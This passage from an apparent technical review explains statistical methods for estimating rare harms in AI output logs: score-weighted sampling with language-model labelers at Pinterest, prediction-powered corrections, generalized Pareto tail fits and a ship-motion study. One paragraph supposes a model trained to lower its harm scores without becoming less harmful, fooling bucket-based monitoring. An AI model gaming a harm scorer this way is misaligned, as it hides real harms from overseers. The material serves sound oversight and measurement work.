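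Each reviewed item therefore counts in inverse proportion to its score. An item that scores 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one that scores 0.9. Although ε prevents bias, it is too small (one millionth in the researchers' simulation) to prevent huge weights. Drawing a fixed share of the sample without regard to risk score, as Renganathan and Booth do in engineering, would protect against them much better.

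A language model receives each sampled item's images and text along with the policy, and returns a label and a short reason. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so Pinterest can label tens of thousands of items a day for a single policy. Before a measurement goes live, the team checks the model's labels against those of policy experts and against the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people recheck a random part of the daily sample.

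The researchers also compared a majority vote of three language model calls with a single trained human reviewer, scoring both against the expert labels. The vote did nearly as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 1.8 points below the reviewer's for one policy and 0.6 points below for another. But when violations are rare, even a tiny false positive rate can distort the estimate.

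Over a year of daily runs, samples drawn using the risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Accuracy improves by a smaller factor because the extra violations have smaller weights. Dobi and colleagues measured accuracy in a simulation with 10,000 labels and 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Without the scores, an interval that narrow would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

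Setting γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. With γ at 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. The square-root rule explains this pattern: at low scores in the simulation, the odds of a violation rise with about the 4.5th power of the score, so the best exponent is a little above 2.

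The team also tested what happens when the risk scores become less informative. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. The effective sample size hardly changed because Pinterest calculates it over all reviewed items, not just the violations, so its dashboards also track the number of violations in the sample.

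Pinterest's system shows that score-based sampling with weights can work every day on a large platform. Each label is a yes or a no, so the system estimates how common violations are but not how severe the worst ones are.

### Using the scores inside the estimate

So far the cheap scores have only determined which outputs people review, but they can also enter the estimate itself. The operator converts each score into a predicted chance of harm g(X), averages the predictions over the whole log, and then uses the reviews to estimate how far off that average is:

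$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(X_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{I_i - g(X_i)}{\pi_i}$$

The first term requires no reviews. The second is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average prediction error. If the predictions are too high by 0.001 on average, the second term averages −0.001 and cancels the error. The total is therefore unbiased for any fixed g, even an inaccurate one.

Skalnes and Oberst point out that three fields arrived at this formula independently. Survey statisticians call it the generalized difference estimator, causal inference researchers call it the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator, and machine learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Machine learning researchers usually apply PPI to a random sample of reviews. Zrnic and Candès's *active statistical inference* uses the same formula but concentrates reviews where the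 model is least certain.

The predictions act as a control variate, like the density ratios in the previous section's multifidelity mixture. In engineering, *Covariance-free Bi-fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis* (Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields, 2024) also combines the two uses of a fast model, with one fast simulation and one accurate one. Its method has to estimate the fast simulation's average, while an operator with a fully scored log can calculate the average prediction exactly.

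The reduction in labels can be large for common outcomes. Zrnic and Candès used survey data to estimate what share of Americans approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. For an equally narrow interval, their method needed over 85% fewer responses than a plain random sample and about 25% fewer than PPI on a random sample, so most of the reduction came from the predictions and not from the choice of whom to ask.

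### What the correction saves when harms are rare

For rare harms, by contrast, predictions reduce the variance very little. Among outputs whose score implies a harm rate of h, the average squared outcome is h without a prediction, and the average squared error is h(1−h) if g correctly predicts h for all of them. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction therefore removes only a fraction h of their contribution to the variance, which is 5% where one output in 20 is harmful and 0.01% where one in 10,000 is. In the three-band example, with 3,000 random outputs reviewed, predicting each band's true rate would reduce the error from 66% to 65%.

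When the operator already samples in bands, predicting the same rate for every output in a band changes nothing, because the two terms cancel. The correction helps only if the scores can separate outputs *within* a band.

A scorer that returns only yes or no can make the estimate much worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance of PPI for this case. Let r and f again be the shares of harms and of harmless outputs that the scorer flags. With m random reviews and a very large log, the variance for rare harms is approximately

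$$\frac{f + (1-r)P}{m}$$

compared with P/m for plain random review. PPI is better only if f is less than rP, which means that more than half of the flags have to be real. For the scorer in the first section, which caught 90% of harms and wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000, PPI would need about 100 times as many reviews as ignoring the scorer when P is 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying the predictions by a weight λ avoids this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that, with the right λ, its variance is no higher than without the predictions. For rare harms and a yes-or-no scorer, the best λ is about equal to the scorer's precision (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful). The reduction in variance is then about recall (the share of harmful outputs that are flagged) times precision. For this scorer that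 is 0.9 × 0.009, or less than 1%. To halve the number of reviews, a scorer with 90% recall would need a precision of about 56%.

In practice the operator also has to estimate λ from the reviews, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed labels, the correction is worthwhile only if the correlation between predictions and labels is above a threshold, which is higher for smaller samples.

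Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap between bands and corrections in real data. On three sets of human preference judgments, a linear correction without bands reduced the squared error by 5% to 38%. With ten bands, the same correction slightly increased the error, because each band had too few labels to fit it well. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, would have removed only 1.00% to 5.27% more error across those datasets and the 19 question-answering systems.

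In the most relevant test of rare outcomes, Wu and colleagues used 142,404 card transactions, of which 223, or about 1 in 640, were fraudulent. Three methods used predictions both to choose which transactions to label and to correct the estimated fraud rate. With about 3,560 labels, the smallest number tested, their 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for random sampling, with or without the correction.

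The researchers suspect that the main causes were the small number of frauds in each sample and a group of frauds that the initial model confidently missed. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. A sample that contains none of these 39 gives an estimate and a standard error that are both too low, so the interval looks precise. This happened even though the researchers mixed score-based selection chances half and half with uniform ones. In two of the methods, the score-based half was proportional to the predicted chance of fraud rather than to its square root, so it favoured high scores more than the square-root rule would.

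Wu and colleagues left the fraud data out of their efficiency comparison because the intervals on it missed the true value too often for their width to be meaningful. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many labels the new method saves when events are rare. The intervals were reliable on the other seven datasets, but on two of those the method did worse than random sampling at every budget.

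Researchers have proposed more cautious ways to choose which outputs to label. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses the noisy estimates caused by poor uncertainty scores, and Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a smoother sampling rule. When Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to their question-answering data, it beat its own random-sampling version for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat simple proportional sampling from bands for only four. None of these outcomes was rare. An operator measuring rare harms should probably work on the bands and the split before trying any correction.

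### Reusing one set of reviews

Pinterest also has a second system, which needs no new labels for each measurement. The company runs hundreds of experiments at a time in which different groups of users see different versions of the product, and labelling a fresh sample for every group would cost too much. The second system covers about 100 of these experiments a day. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, divide the model scores into buckets, typically ten, and use the daily labelled sample to estimate the share of views in each bucket that belong to a given content category. For a group of users G, the estimate is

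$$\hat P(G) = \sum_b c_b(G)\,\hat P_b$$

where c_b(G) is the share of the group's views in bucket b, which the logs show exactly, and P̂_b is the bucket's estimated rate across the whole platform. For categories with rare positives or bunched scores, the system merges neighbouring buckets until each has enough labels and enough positives.

This estimate is the first term of the difference estimator without the second, which would correct the prediction using reviews from the group itself. It is therefore right only if outputs with a given score are harmful at the same rate in the group as on the whole platform.

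That assumption has mostly held up at Pinterest. In about 300 comparisons with direct labelling by a language model, the bucket method's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable because the direct estimates have sampling error too.

The results for *changes* are less reassuring. In one experiment, Pinterest removed items that scored above a threshold in one of two categories. Direct labelling gave reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points, while the bucket method gave 1.03 and 0.49, each about 50% larger. Sampling error could explain part of the gap.

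To detect smaller effects, the system calculates the difference between groups each day and tests whether the differences consistently have the same sign. In one experiment, this test found a significant reduction of about 4%, where a single direct comparison was inconclusive. But if a change to the product also alters what a score means, the resulting bias will have the same sign every day and will look like a real effect.

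The assumption can fail even between ordinary groups. Xu and colleagues give the example of AI-generated images, which may be more common among art than among home decor items with the same score. It can also fail when a developer trains an AI model against the scorer. Suppose the model in the three-band example is trained to get lower scores, and the 10,000 high-band outputs all move to the low band without becoming any less harmful. The estimate based on the old bucket rates would fall from 770 harms to 271. A weighted estimate from fresh reviews would still be unbiased, though much noisier.

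Xu and colleagues suggest testing whether bucket rates differ between groups and using separate rates where they do, but they have not yet automated this. This test has little power when harms are rare. After the shift in the example, a sample of 1,776 reviews from the low band would contain about one harm on average, and nearly a third of such samples would contain none.

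## Fitting the tail above a high threshold

A weighted sample can estimate how many outputs lie above a threshold u. It gives much less information about how far above u the worst ones lie, because the sample rarely contains them. Peaks-over-threshold fitting estimates their severity from cases that are bad but less extreme, which reviewers find more often. The standard method uses a random sample in which every case counts equally, so a sample chosen by score needs a weighted version. *Sampling Low-Fidelity Outputs for Estimation of High-Fidelity Density and Its Tails*, by Kim, O'Connor and colleagues, applies such a version to ship motions.

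### The theorem

In the mid-1970s, James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that the upper tails of very different distributions have nearly the same form far enough out. Keep only the cases above u and record the *excess* Y − u of each. As u rises towards the highest possible severity y\*, which may be infinite, the distribution of the excesses approaches a member of one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. In symbols, there is a positive scale σ(u) such that

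$$\lim_{u \to y^*} \Pr\big(Y-u > \sigma(u)\,y \mid Y>u\big) = (1+\xi y)_+^{-1/\xi}, \qquad y \ge 0$$

The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. When the shape ξ is 0, the right-hand side is e^(−y). *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem, which gives a similar approximation for averages.

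The theorem has a condition, which Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, state in terms of rarity. Let b(t) be the severity that one output in t exceeds. There must be a positive function A(t) such that, for every c > 0,

$$\frac{b(ct)-b(t)}{A(t)} \to \frac{c^{\xi}-1}{\xi} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with log c on the right when ξ is 0. This means that, far enough out, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the severity by 10^ξ times as much as the previous one did. The steps are equal if ξ is 0. If ξ is 0.3, each step is about twice as large as the last, and if ξ is −0.2, each is about 0.63 times as large.

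Engelke and colleagues note that most well-known distributions meet this condition. Some distributions that take only whole-number values, including the Poisson, do not, because the jumps between values stay large relative to the remaining tail probability. A severity scale with a handful of levels has the same problem.

### What the shape means

In practice, the analyst stops at some finite u and treats the limit as an approximation:

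$$\Pr(Y-u>y \mid Y>u) \approx \begin{cases}(1+\xi y/\sigma)_+^{-1/\xi}, & \xi \neq 0\\ e^{-y/\sigma}, & \xi = 0\end{cases}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how the tail behaves further out.

If ξ is negative, the tail ends at σ/|ξ| above u. For example, if a bus leaves every ten minutes and a passenger arrives at a random moment, the wait can't exceed ten minutes, and its tail has ξ = −1.

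If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, like the distribution of the time until a radioactive atom decays. An atom that has already lasted a thousand years has the same expected remaining life as a new one.

If ξ is positive, the tail falls off like a power law, so cases far beyond anything on record are much more likely than under an exponential tail. For example, Merz (2022) reports that flood peaks often have heavier tails than an exponential, which surprises flood managers because people intuitively expect light tails.

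The average excess makes the difference concrete. For ξ below 1, the average excess over u is σ/(1−ξ). Over a higher threshold v, the excesses again follow a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ, and their average is

$$\mathrm{E}(Y-v \mid Y>v) = \frac{\sigma+\xi(v-u)}{1-\xi}$$

As v rises, this average shrinks if ξ is negative, stays the same if ξ is zero and grows if ξ is positive.

### Fitting the curve and checking it

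The usual fit has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Take the excesses y₁, …, y_k of the k cases above it.
3. Find the σ and ξ under which those excesses would have been most likely.
4. Check the fit, then repeat it at other thresholds.

Step 3 maximises the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\sigma,\xi) = -k\log\sigma - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\xi}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\Big(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If the analyst fixes ξ at 0, the best σ is simply the average excess. Otherwise a computer searches for both values. When ξ is above −1/2, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, and the standard error of ξ is about

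$$\frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Belzile and Davison warn that this approximation may be poor in small samples and that the estimates can be heavily biased. They suggest using at least about 20 exceedances.

Analysts check the fit with several plots. A quantile-quantile plot compares the observed excesses with those the fitted curve predicts, and the points should lie near a straight line. A mean excess plot shows the average excess over each candidate threshold u, which should follow a straight line with slope ξ/(1−ξ) once u is high enough. A parameter stability plot repeats the fit at many thresholds to show whether ξ and the adjusted scale σ − ξu become stable. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (Papastathopoulos and Tawn, 2011) describes the usual rule of taking the lowest u above which both estimates are stable.

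Fits at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so a run of similar estimates in these plots is weaker evidence than it appears. Formal tests are also limited. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that failing to reject the generalized Pareto distribution doesn't prove that the excesses follow it. Analyses of toxicity scores have already produced false findings of heavy tails.

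The standard errors also assume independent cases. Heavy rain often falls on consecutive days, so early users of the method kept only the largest value from each cluster. AI logs probably have clusters too. One user who keeps pushing a model towards a harmful answer can produce twenty severe outputs in an hour, and these contain much less information about the tail than twenty from unrelated conversations.

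### Choosing the threshold

Setting u too low brings ordinary cases into the fit, and their pattern may differ from the tail's, while setting it too high leaves few cases and makes the estimates very noisy. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for balancing these errors and found none entirely satisfactory. They say that most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail, so there is no correct threshold.

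They applied many of the procedures to daily summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Among the methods that fit a generalized Pareto curve or an extension of it, the chosen thresholds ranged from 14 to 53 mm, which left between 663 and 34 rainy days for the fit. The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the estimates of the 100-year rainfall were fairly close, between 108 and 125 mm. Another 21 methods, most of which use an estimator that assumes a positive ξ, gave estimates of the 100-year rainfall from 48 to 348 mm.

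The close agreement within the first group offers limited reassurance because a 100-year event lies within the range of the data, which cover 139 summers. The fits with the lowest and highest ξ differ by 15% where data constrain them, but by almost a factor of two when extended to a 10,000-year event, for which they give about 210 mm and 400 mm.

A good fit can also have the wrong ξ. The tail of a normal distribution has a ξ of 0 in the limit, but it converges extremely slowly. When Belzile and Davison fitted the curve to ten million simulated excesses above the 99th percentile, the best-fitting ξ was −0.088. The fitted curve matched the true quantiles well down to tail probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The match must fail farther into the tail, because a curve with a negative ξ has an upper limit and the normal distribution has none.

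In their simulations, the researchers estimated the value exceeded once in 1,000 cases. The threshold that gave the most accurate estimate was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles. An AI log needs a much higher threshold, because well over 90% of the outputs are harmless and the top tenth would consist mostly of outputs with no severity. The fit can therefore use only a tiny share of the log, and nearly all of a random sample would fall below the threshold and be unusable for the fit.

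### From the curve to extreme severities

Let P be the share of outputs above u, and let a be a smaller share. The fitted curve gives the severity that a share a of outputs exceeds:

$$q_a = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{P}{a}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

or u + σ log(P/a) when ξ is 0. CVaR for the worst share a is this severity plus the average excess over it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = q_a+\frac{\sigma+\xi(q_a-u)}{1-\xi}$$

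The second formula requires ξ to be below 1, because the average excess is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A sample still has a finite average in that case, but the average tends to grow with the sample size, so it doesn't estimate anything.

Suppose one output in 1,000 exceeds u and σ is 1. The table gives distances above u for three values of ξ.

| ξ | Exceeded once in 10,000 outputs | Once in a million | Once in a billion | CVaR, worst millionth |
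|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 207 | 34.5 |

If severity were the length of a runaway response in thousands of words and u were 10,000 words, the once-in-a-million response would have about 13,700, 16,900 or 33,100 words, depending on the curve. The three curves are hard to tell apart at 1 in 10,000, where a reviewer might find a few cases. At one in a billion, the excess over u is 44 times as large on the highest curve as on the lowest.

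An analyst would need about 50,000 random reviews to find 50 exceedances. If the estimate of ξ from those exceedances is 0, its standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. Over that interval, with σ held at 1, the once-in-a-million severity ranges from 3.1 to 21.1 above u.

Holding σ fixed exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat. The fit also estimates σ, and samples that give a high ξ tend to give a low σ, so the two errors partly cancel. Allowing for both reduces the standard error of the once-in-a-million severity by about a quarter, from 3.4 to 2.6. The uncertainty also extends much further above the estimate than below it, so a symmetric interval would be misleading.

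The estimate improves slowly with more data. With 500 exceedances, the range from ξ alone narrows to between 5.2 and 9.5, but finding that many by random sampling takes half a million reviews. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) finds that extrapolation becomes unstable with too few extreme observations, and calls this an "inherent applicability boundary" of the approach.

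A range from 3.1 to 21.1 is wide, but it still improves on the raw sample. Without a fitted curve, the analyst could only report the worst of the 50,000 cases, and that figure would almost certainly be too low. If ξ is 0, it would typically lie about 4 above u, well short of 6.9. The fit instead extrapolates by a fixed rule and gives a margin of error. In *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021), raw estimates became strongly biased once the expected number of sampled cases beyond the target fell below one, while extrapolated estimates stayed roughly unbiased.

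### Harms that are not in the sample

The margin of error covers only harms that belong to the same tail as the sampled ones. Suppose that almost all the exceedances in the example are insulting replies, with ξ equal to 0, but that the model also gives working instructions for a weapon once in 500,000 outputs. Reviewers would rate each set of instructions at 50 above u. A random sample of 50,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the fit to the insults would look excellent at every threshold and put the once-in-a-million severity at about 6.9. The true figure is 50, far above even the top of the interval (21.1), because two outputs in a million are weapon instructions.

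The theorem still holds for this log, but only if u is high enough to exclude the insults, and nobody has data above that level. No plot or test of the sampled excesses can detect this problem. An analyst can learn about the second kind of harm only by finding an example or from other evidence that the model can produce it.

### How far may one extrapolate?

Statisticians and hydrologists have argued for decades about extrapolating far beyond the data. Defenders say that decisions such as how high to build a dike require an estimate. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) says that extreme value theory has no serious competitors beyond the observed sample. Engelke and colleagues add that any method needs some assumption about regions without data, and they consider the theory's assumptions mild.

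Hall, Peng and Tajvidi (2002), in *Effect of extrapolation on coverage accuracy of prediction intervals*, reached a still more optimistic result for tails that behave approximately like a power law. They showed that one can predict "exponentially far into the future" without serious errors, even when the fitted model is only approximately right. But this result assumes that the approximate power law holds across the whole range of the extrapolation, which sceptics doubt.

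The hydrologist Vít Klemeš, the most outspoken of them, argued in *Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1997) that most of the "models" behind extreme flood probabilities are interpolation formulas, which can be dangerous when used for extrapolation. "We have no hydrology of disasters," he wrote. His later *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions* disputes the claim that more refined mathematics has made extrapolated tails any more credible than those produced by the empirical methods of 50 years earlier.

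*Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) says that extrapolation requires an "act of faith" that the mathematical regularities of the far tail already hold in the range of the data. The theorem guarantees that they hold far enough into the tail, but not that they hold by 1 in 1,000, or that a curve fitted there will still be accurate at 1 in a million.

A disaster in Venezuela gave both sides some support. In December 1999, extreme rain caused deadly floods and landslides on the coast near Caracas. According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020), an earlier analysis of the annual maxima up to 1998 implied that such rain should occur about once in 18 million years. Sceptics can cite this absurd figure, and defenders can reply that more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable ones, although the researchers who built those models already knew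 about the disaster.

Forecasting contests are a fairer test, because the entrants don't know the answer. In a 2025 contest, teams received four runs of a climate model, each 165 years long, and had to estimate how often three kinds of extreme rainfall occurred across 50 runs. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2025) describes the winning entry, which fixed ξ at 0 and chose thresholds mainly by how well the fitted curve predicted the few largest observations.

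For one of the three events, the winners distrusted that rule and picked a higher threshold because its quantile-quantile plot looked better. They estimated 0.12 events per run, but the true frequency was 0.24. The two lower thresholds that the rule favoured would have given 0.22 and 0.26. Simple extrapolation can therefore work well, but this event was barely beyond the data, since it occurred about once in 690 years and the teams had 660 years of data. Even so, the choice of threshold alone changed the estimate by about a factor of two. The data and the test also came from the same climate model, so the test could not include a new kind of storm.

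Fixing ξ, as the winners did, makes the estimates more stable but hides uncertainty. In the AI example with 50 exceedances, fixing ξ at 0 would narrow the interval for the once-in-a-million severity to between 5.0 and 8.8, but all of the extra precision would come from that assumption. Fitting one type of distribution to all the data instead of only the tail can also narrow the intervals. Schmith, Arnbjerg-Nielsen and Christiansen (2025) warn in *The Risk of Negatively Biased and Overconfident Return Level Estimates* that a popular version of this can give estimates that are too low and too certain.

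The most cautious rule is not to extrapolate at all. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a simulation study of the atmosphere, says that it is generally unsafe to use n years of annual maxima to estimate events rarer than once in n years. Applied to 50,000 random reviews, this rule would mean estimating nothing rarer than 1 in 50,000. The once-in-a-million severity is 20 times rarer than that, so the rule would exclude it and remove the main reason for fitting a curve.

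A reasonable limit for an AI log probably lies between these positions. Extrapolating somewhat beyond the sample is easiest to justify when the exceedances are all one kind of harm, from one model and a stable mix of users. Going far beyond the sample is hard to justify even if the method's assumptions hold, because with 50 exceedances, uncertainty in ξ alone means the once-in-a-billion severity could be anywhere from 3.5 to 167 above u, which is too wide a range to guide decisions.

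## Joining score-based sampling to a tail fit

In the previous section's example, finding 50 exceedances took about 50,000 random reviews. Choosing outputs by score could find as many with far fewer reviews, but those exceedances would have unequal weights. Kim and colleagues combined score-based sampling with a tail fit to study how violently a ship moves in rough seas.

They used two computer codes that simulate a ship in random waves, in half-hour records. SimpleCode takes 2 to 3 seconds per record. The Large Amplitude Motion Program (LAMP) is more accurate but takes 15 to 20 minutes or longer. A random seed fixes the waves, so both codes can simulate the same ship in the same sea. Let X be the largest motion in a record as computed by SimpleCode, and Y the largest as computed by LAMP. They wanted to estimate the distribution of Y, especially its tails.

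Each simulated sea is the sum of a few hundred regular waves with random phases. The methods of Peherstorfer and colleagues would need a sampling density over all those phases, which is very hard to fit. Kim and colleagues avoid this by sampling on X, a single number.

### The algorithm

1. Run the fast code on N seeds.
2. Run the accurate code on every seed whose fast result is among the r highest or the r lowest.
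3. Choose another m₀ seeds from between these two cuts, using a sampling density p(x), and run the accurate code on those too.
4. Give each accurate run a weight equal to the number of fast records it stands for.
5. Estimate the middle of the distribution of Y by smoothing the weighted results.
6. Fit a generalized Pareto curve to each tail, using the same weights.

A record beyond either cut was certain to be chosen, so it stands only for itself. With f(x) as the density of the fast results, the weights are

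$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{beyond the cuts}\\[4pt] \dfrac{N f(x)}{m_0\,p(x)} & \text{between them}\end{cases}$$

The second line divides the number of fast records near x by the number of accurate runs there. Step 5 uses *kernel smoothing*, which replaces each result with a narrow bell curve K of width h and adds up the curves:

$$\hat f_Y(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,K_h(y-Y_i)$$

This works only where there are results to smooth. Beyond a high threshold u, which is a value of Y and not of X, the fitted curve takes over. Its σ and ξ maximise a weighted version of the usual log-likelihood, where yᵢ is the excess Yᵢ − u:

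$$\ell_w(\sigma,\xi) = -\sum_{Y_i>u} w_i\left[\log\sigma + \Big(1+\frac{1}{\xi}\Big)\log\Big(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\Big)\right]$$

An exceedance with weight 20 therefore affects the fit as much as 20 identical exceedances with weight 1. The fitted curve describes only the excesses, so the method multiplies it by the estimated share of records above u, which is the sum of the exceedances' weights divided by N.

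### Where to spend the accurate runs

The density p(x) in step 3 is a free choice. Kim and colleagues choose it so that the estimated density of Y has the same *relative* variance everywhere between the cuts. Suppose that Y equals μ(X) exactly, where μ is an increasing function. For m accurate runs that have density g(x) along the X axis, the relative variance at y = μ(x) is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{C}{h}\cdot\frac{\mu'(x)}{g(x)} - 1\right)$$

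where C depends only on the shape of the bell curve. This is constant if g is proportional to the slope μ′. The ratio g/μ′ is the density of accurate runs along the Y axis, so the rule amounts to spreading the accurate results evenly over their range. If μ is a straight line, its slope is constant and the best p is uniform. If μ is steeper in some places, those places need more runs.

The rule needs μ, which nobody knows in advance. The study's adaptive version starts with a few uniformly chosen runs, fits a piecewise linear function to them, and uses its slopes to choose the next run. It refits the function after each run and leaves the starting runs out of the final estimate. If the relation is noisy, the relative variance is no longer exactly constant, but it stays nearly constant when the noise is small. If the noise grows with the result, taking logarithms of Y first can even it out.

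Sampling uniformly over scores would be a poor choice for most AI logs. In the three-band log of a million outputs, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with the low band covering scores up to 0.1 and the middle band scores up to 0.5. Spreading 3,000 reviews evenly over the scores would put only 300 in the low band, where each would represent 3,000 outputs. The estimated number of harms would have a relative standard error of about 69%, slightly worse than the 66% from random review. Large weights in the middle of the range were acceptable in the ship study because records there rarely produce an extreme accurate result. The study also used as many runs on the lowest records as on the highest, which an operator interested only in harm would not do. The researchers note that the method can favour one tail if X and Y are strongly correlated.

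### What the simulations found

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three invented relations between X and Y: a straight line, a zigzag and an exponential curve. Each test used 150 accurate runs, with 25 for the highest fast results, 25 for the lowest and 100 for results in between. They chose these from 6 million fast results for the straight line and 1 million for the others, and repeated each test 100 times.

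In the straight-line test, the weighted tail fit recovered the true tail beyond the observed data. The adaptive version, which had to learn the relation, also came close. Smoothing alone estimated the far tail poorly, even with 6 million random accurate results.

The same test failed with only 100,000 fast results, although the number of accurate runs was still 150. X follows a normal distribution up to 4 and has a heavier, exponential tail beyond that. Y is three times X plus noise, and its tail changes form at around 30. The 25th-highest of 100,000 fast results is typically about 4.1, corresponding to a Y of about 12. With 6 million fast results, it is about 12.3, corresponding to a Y of about 37. The smaller pool therefore put the threshold too low, and the curve fitted the wrong part of the distribution.

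More accurate runs from the same pool would not have solved this, because the pool contained too few records from the true tail. For an AI log, N is the number of scored outputs, so a longer log can help even if the number of reviews stays the same. But someone still has to know where the tail changes form. The researchers say the threshold should ideally be chosen using the physics of the problem, and an AI log has no equivalent theory.

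### The ship result

For the real application, Kim and colleagues used pitch, the rocking of the ship from bow to stern. They ran the fast code on 100,000 seeds and the accurate code on 200 of them: the 50 highest, the 50 lowest and 100 spread uniformly between them. The relation between the two codes' results looked roughly linear, which supports the uniform choice.

At the stated speeds, the fast runs take 56 to 83 hours of computing and the accurate runs take at least 50 to 67, so the fast runs are a large part of the total computing time. Six million fast runs would have taken at least 139 days. Running the accurate code on all 100,000 seeds would have taken about three years or more.

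The researchers set the upper threshold at the 30th-largest accurate result and estimated ξ at about −0.21 and σ at about 0.45. A negative ξ implies an upper limit on the motion, here about 2.1 above the threshold. The fitted tail was lighter than the one from smoothing alone, which the researchers would not trust beyond the data. Unlike the simulations, this application had no known answer to compare with, so the result shows that the procedure is practical but not that the fitted tail is right.

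### The assumptions behind the method

The theory behind the sampling rule assumes that the accurate result is a function of the fast result plus noise:

$$Y = \mu(X) + s(X)\,\varepsilon$$

The noise ε is independent of X, although its size s may vary with X. The method also works well only if X and Y depend strongly on each other, so that when the fast result is extreme, the accurate one usually is too.

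This holds for only some ship motions. For heave, the up-and-down motion, Kim and colleagues ran the accurate code on the 20 highest and 20 lowest of 2,000 fast records, and the results covered a much wider range than those from 20 random records. For roll, the side-to-side motion, the two codes' results were only weakly related, even though both codes simulated the same waves. The study gives no tail estimate for roll.

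The overall correlation can be a poor guide to whether the method will work. In the straight-line simulation, the noise had twice the spread of the signal, so the correlation across random records was only about 0.45. The method still succeeded because the noise mattered less among the extremes. *Tail dependence*, written λ, is the more relevant measure. It is the chance that a case in the top fraction by X is also in the same top fraction by Y, as that fraction shrinks towards zero. If the noise in the simulation was normal, λ was about 0.62.

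The researchers mention but did not study relations in which μ takes one of two values at random for the same X. A scorer that misses some severe outputs could produce such a relation, since most outputs with a given low score would be harmless and a few would be severe.

### Why the confidence intervals can be too narrow

For the tail of the ship data, the study combines a confidence interval for the share of records above u with one for the height of the fitted curve. Each has a confidence level of about 97.5%, and multiplying their endpoints gives an approximate 95% interval if the two estimates are independent.

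The interval for the share uses the weights correctly, but the formula for the curve's interval uses only the number of exceedances, as if they all had equal weight. With 30 exceedances and a ξ of −0.21, the usual standard error is 0.14, and the 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.49 to 0.07. Even with equal weights, the data can't rule out a tail with no upper limit.

If all 30 exceedances came from the 50 highest fast records, their weights would all be 1 and the formula would be appropriate. But the weight jumps to about 12 just below the cut if the fast results are normally distributed. If three of the 30 exceedances came from just below the cut, the effective sample size of all 30 would be about 9, and the standard error of ξ would be about 0.26 instead of 0.14.

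The independence assumption also becomes doubtful, because one exceedance with a large weight raises the estimated share above u and pulls the fitted curve towards its own severity. Errors in the share and the curve can therefore be related. The simulations did not test these intervals. In the ship application, the researchers also adjusted the thresholds to keep ξ above −1/2, where their formula is valid, and the interval does not account for this choice. The lower tail's estimate, −0.48, is just above that limit.

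### What a correct interval needs

Survey statisticians call this kind of design *two-phase sampling*. It takes a cheap measurement of every case, then an expensive one of a subsample selected with known probabilities. Bertail, Chautru and Clémençon (2015), in *Tail index estimation based on survey data*, show that ignoring the sampling plan generally biases estimates of a heavy tail. The *Hill estimator* estimates a positive ξ by averaging log(Y/u) over the exceedances, and they adapt it to account for the survey design. They prove that their version converges to the true ξ under conditions on the chances of selecting each case and each pair of cases. They also prove that, in one specific setting, its errors become normally distributed as the sample grows, which simple confidence intervals require. The Hill estimator applies only to positive ξ, so it would not suit the ship data.

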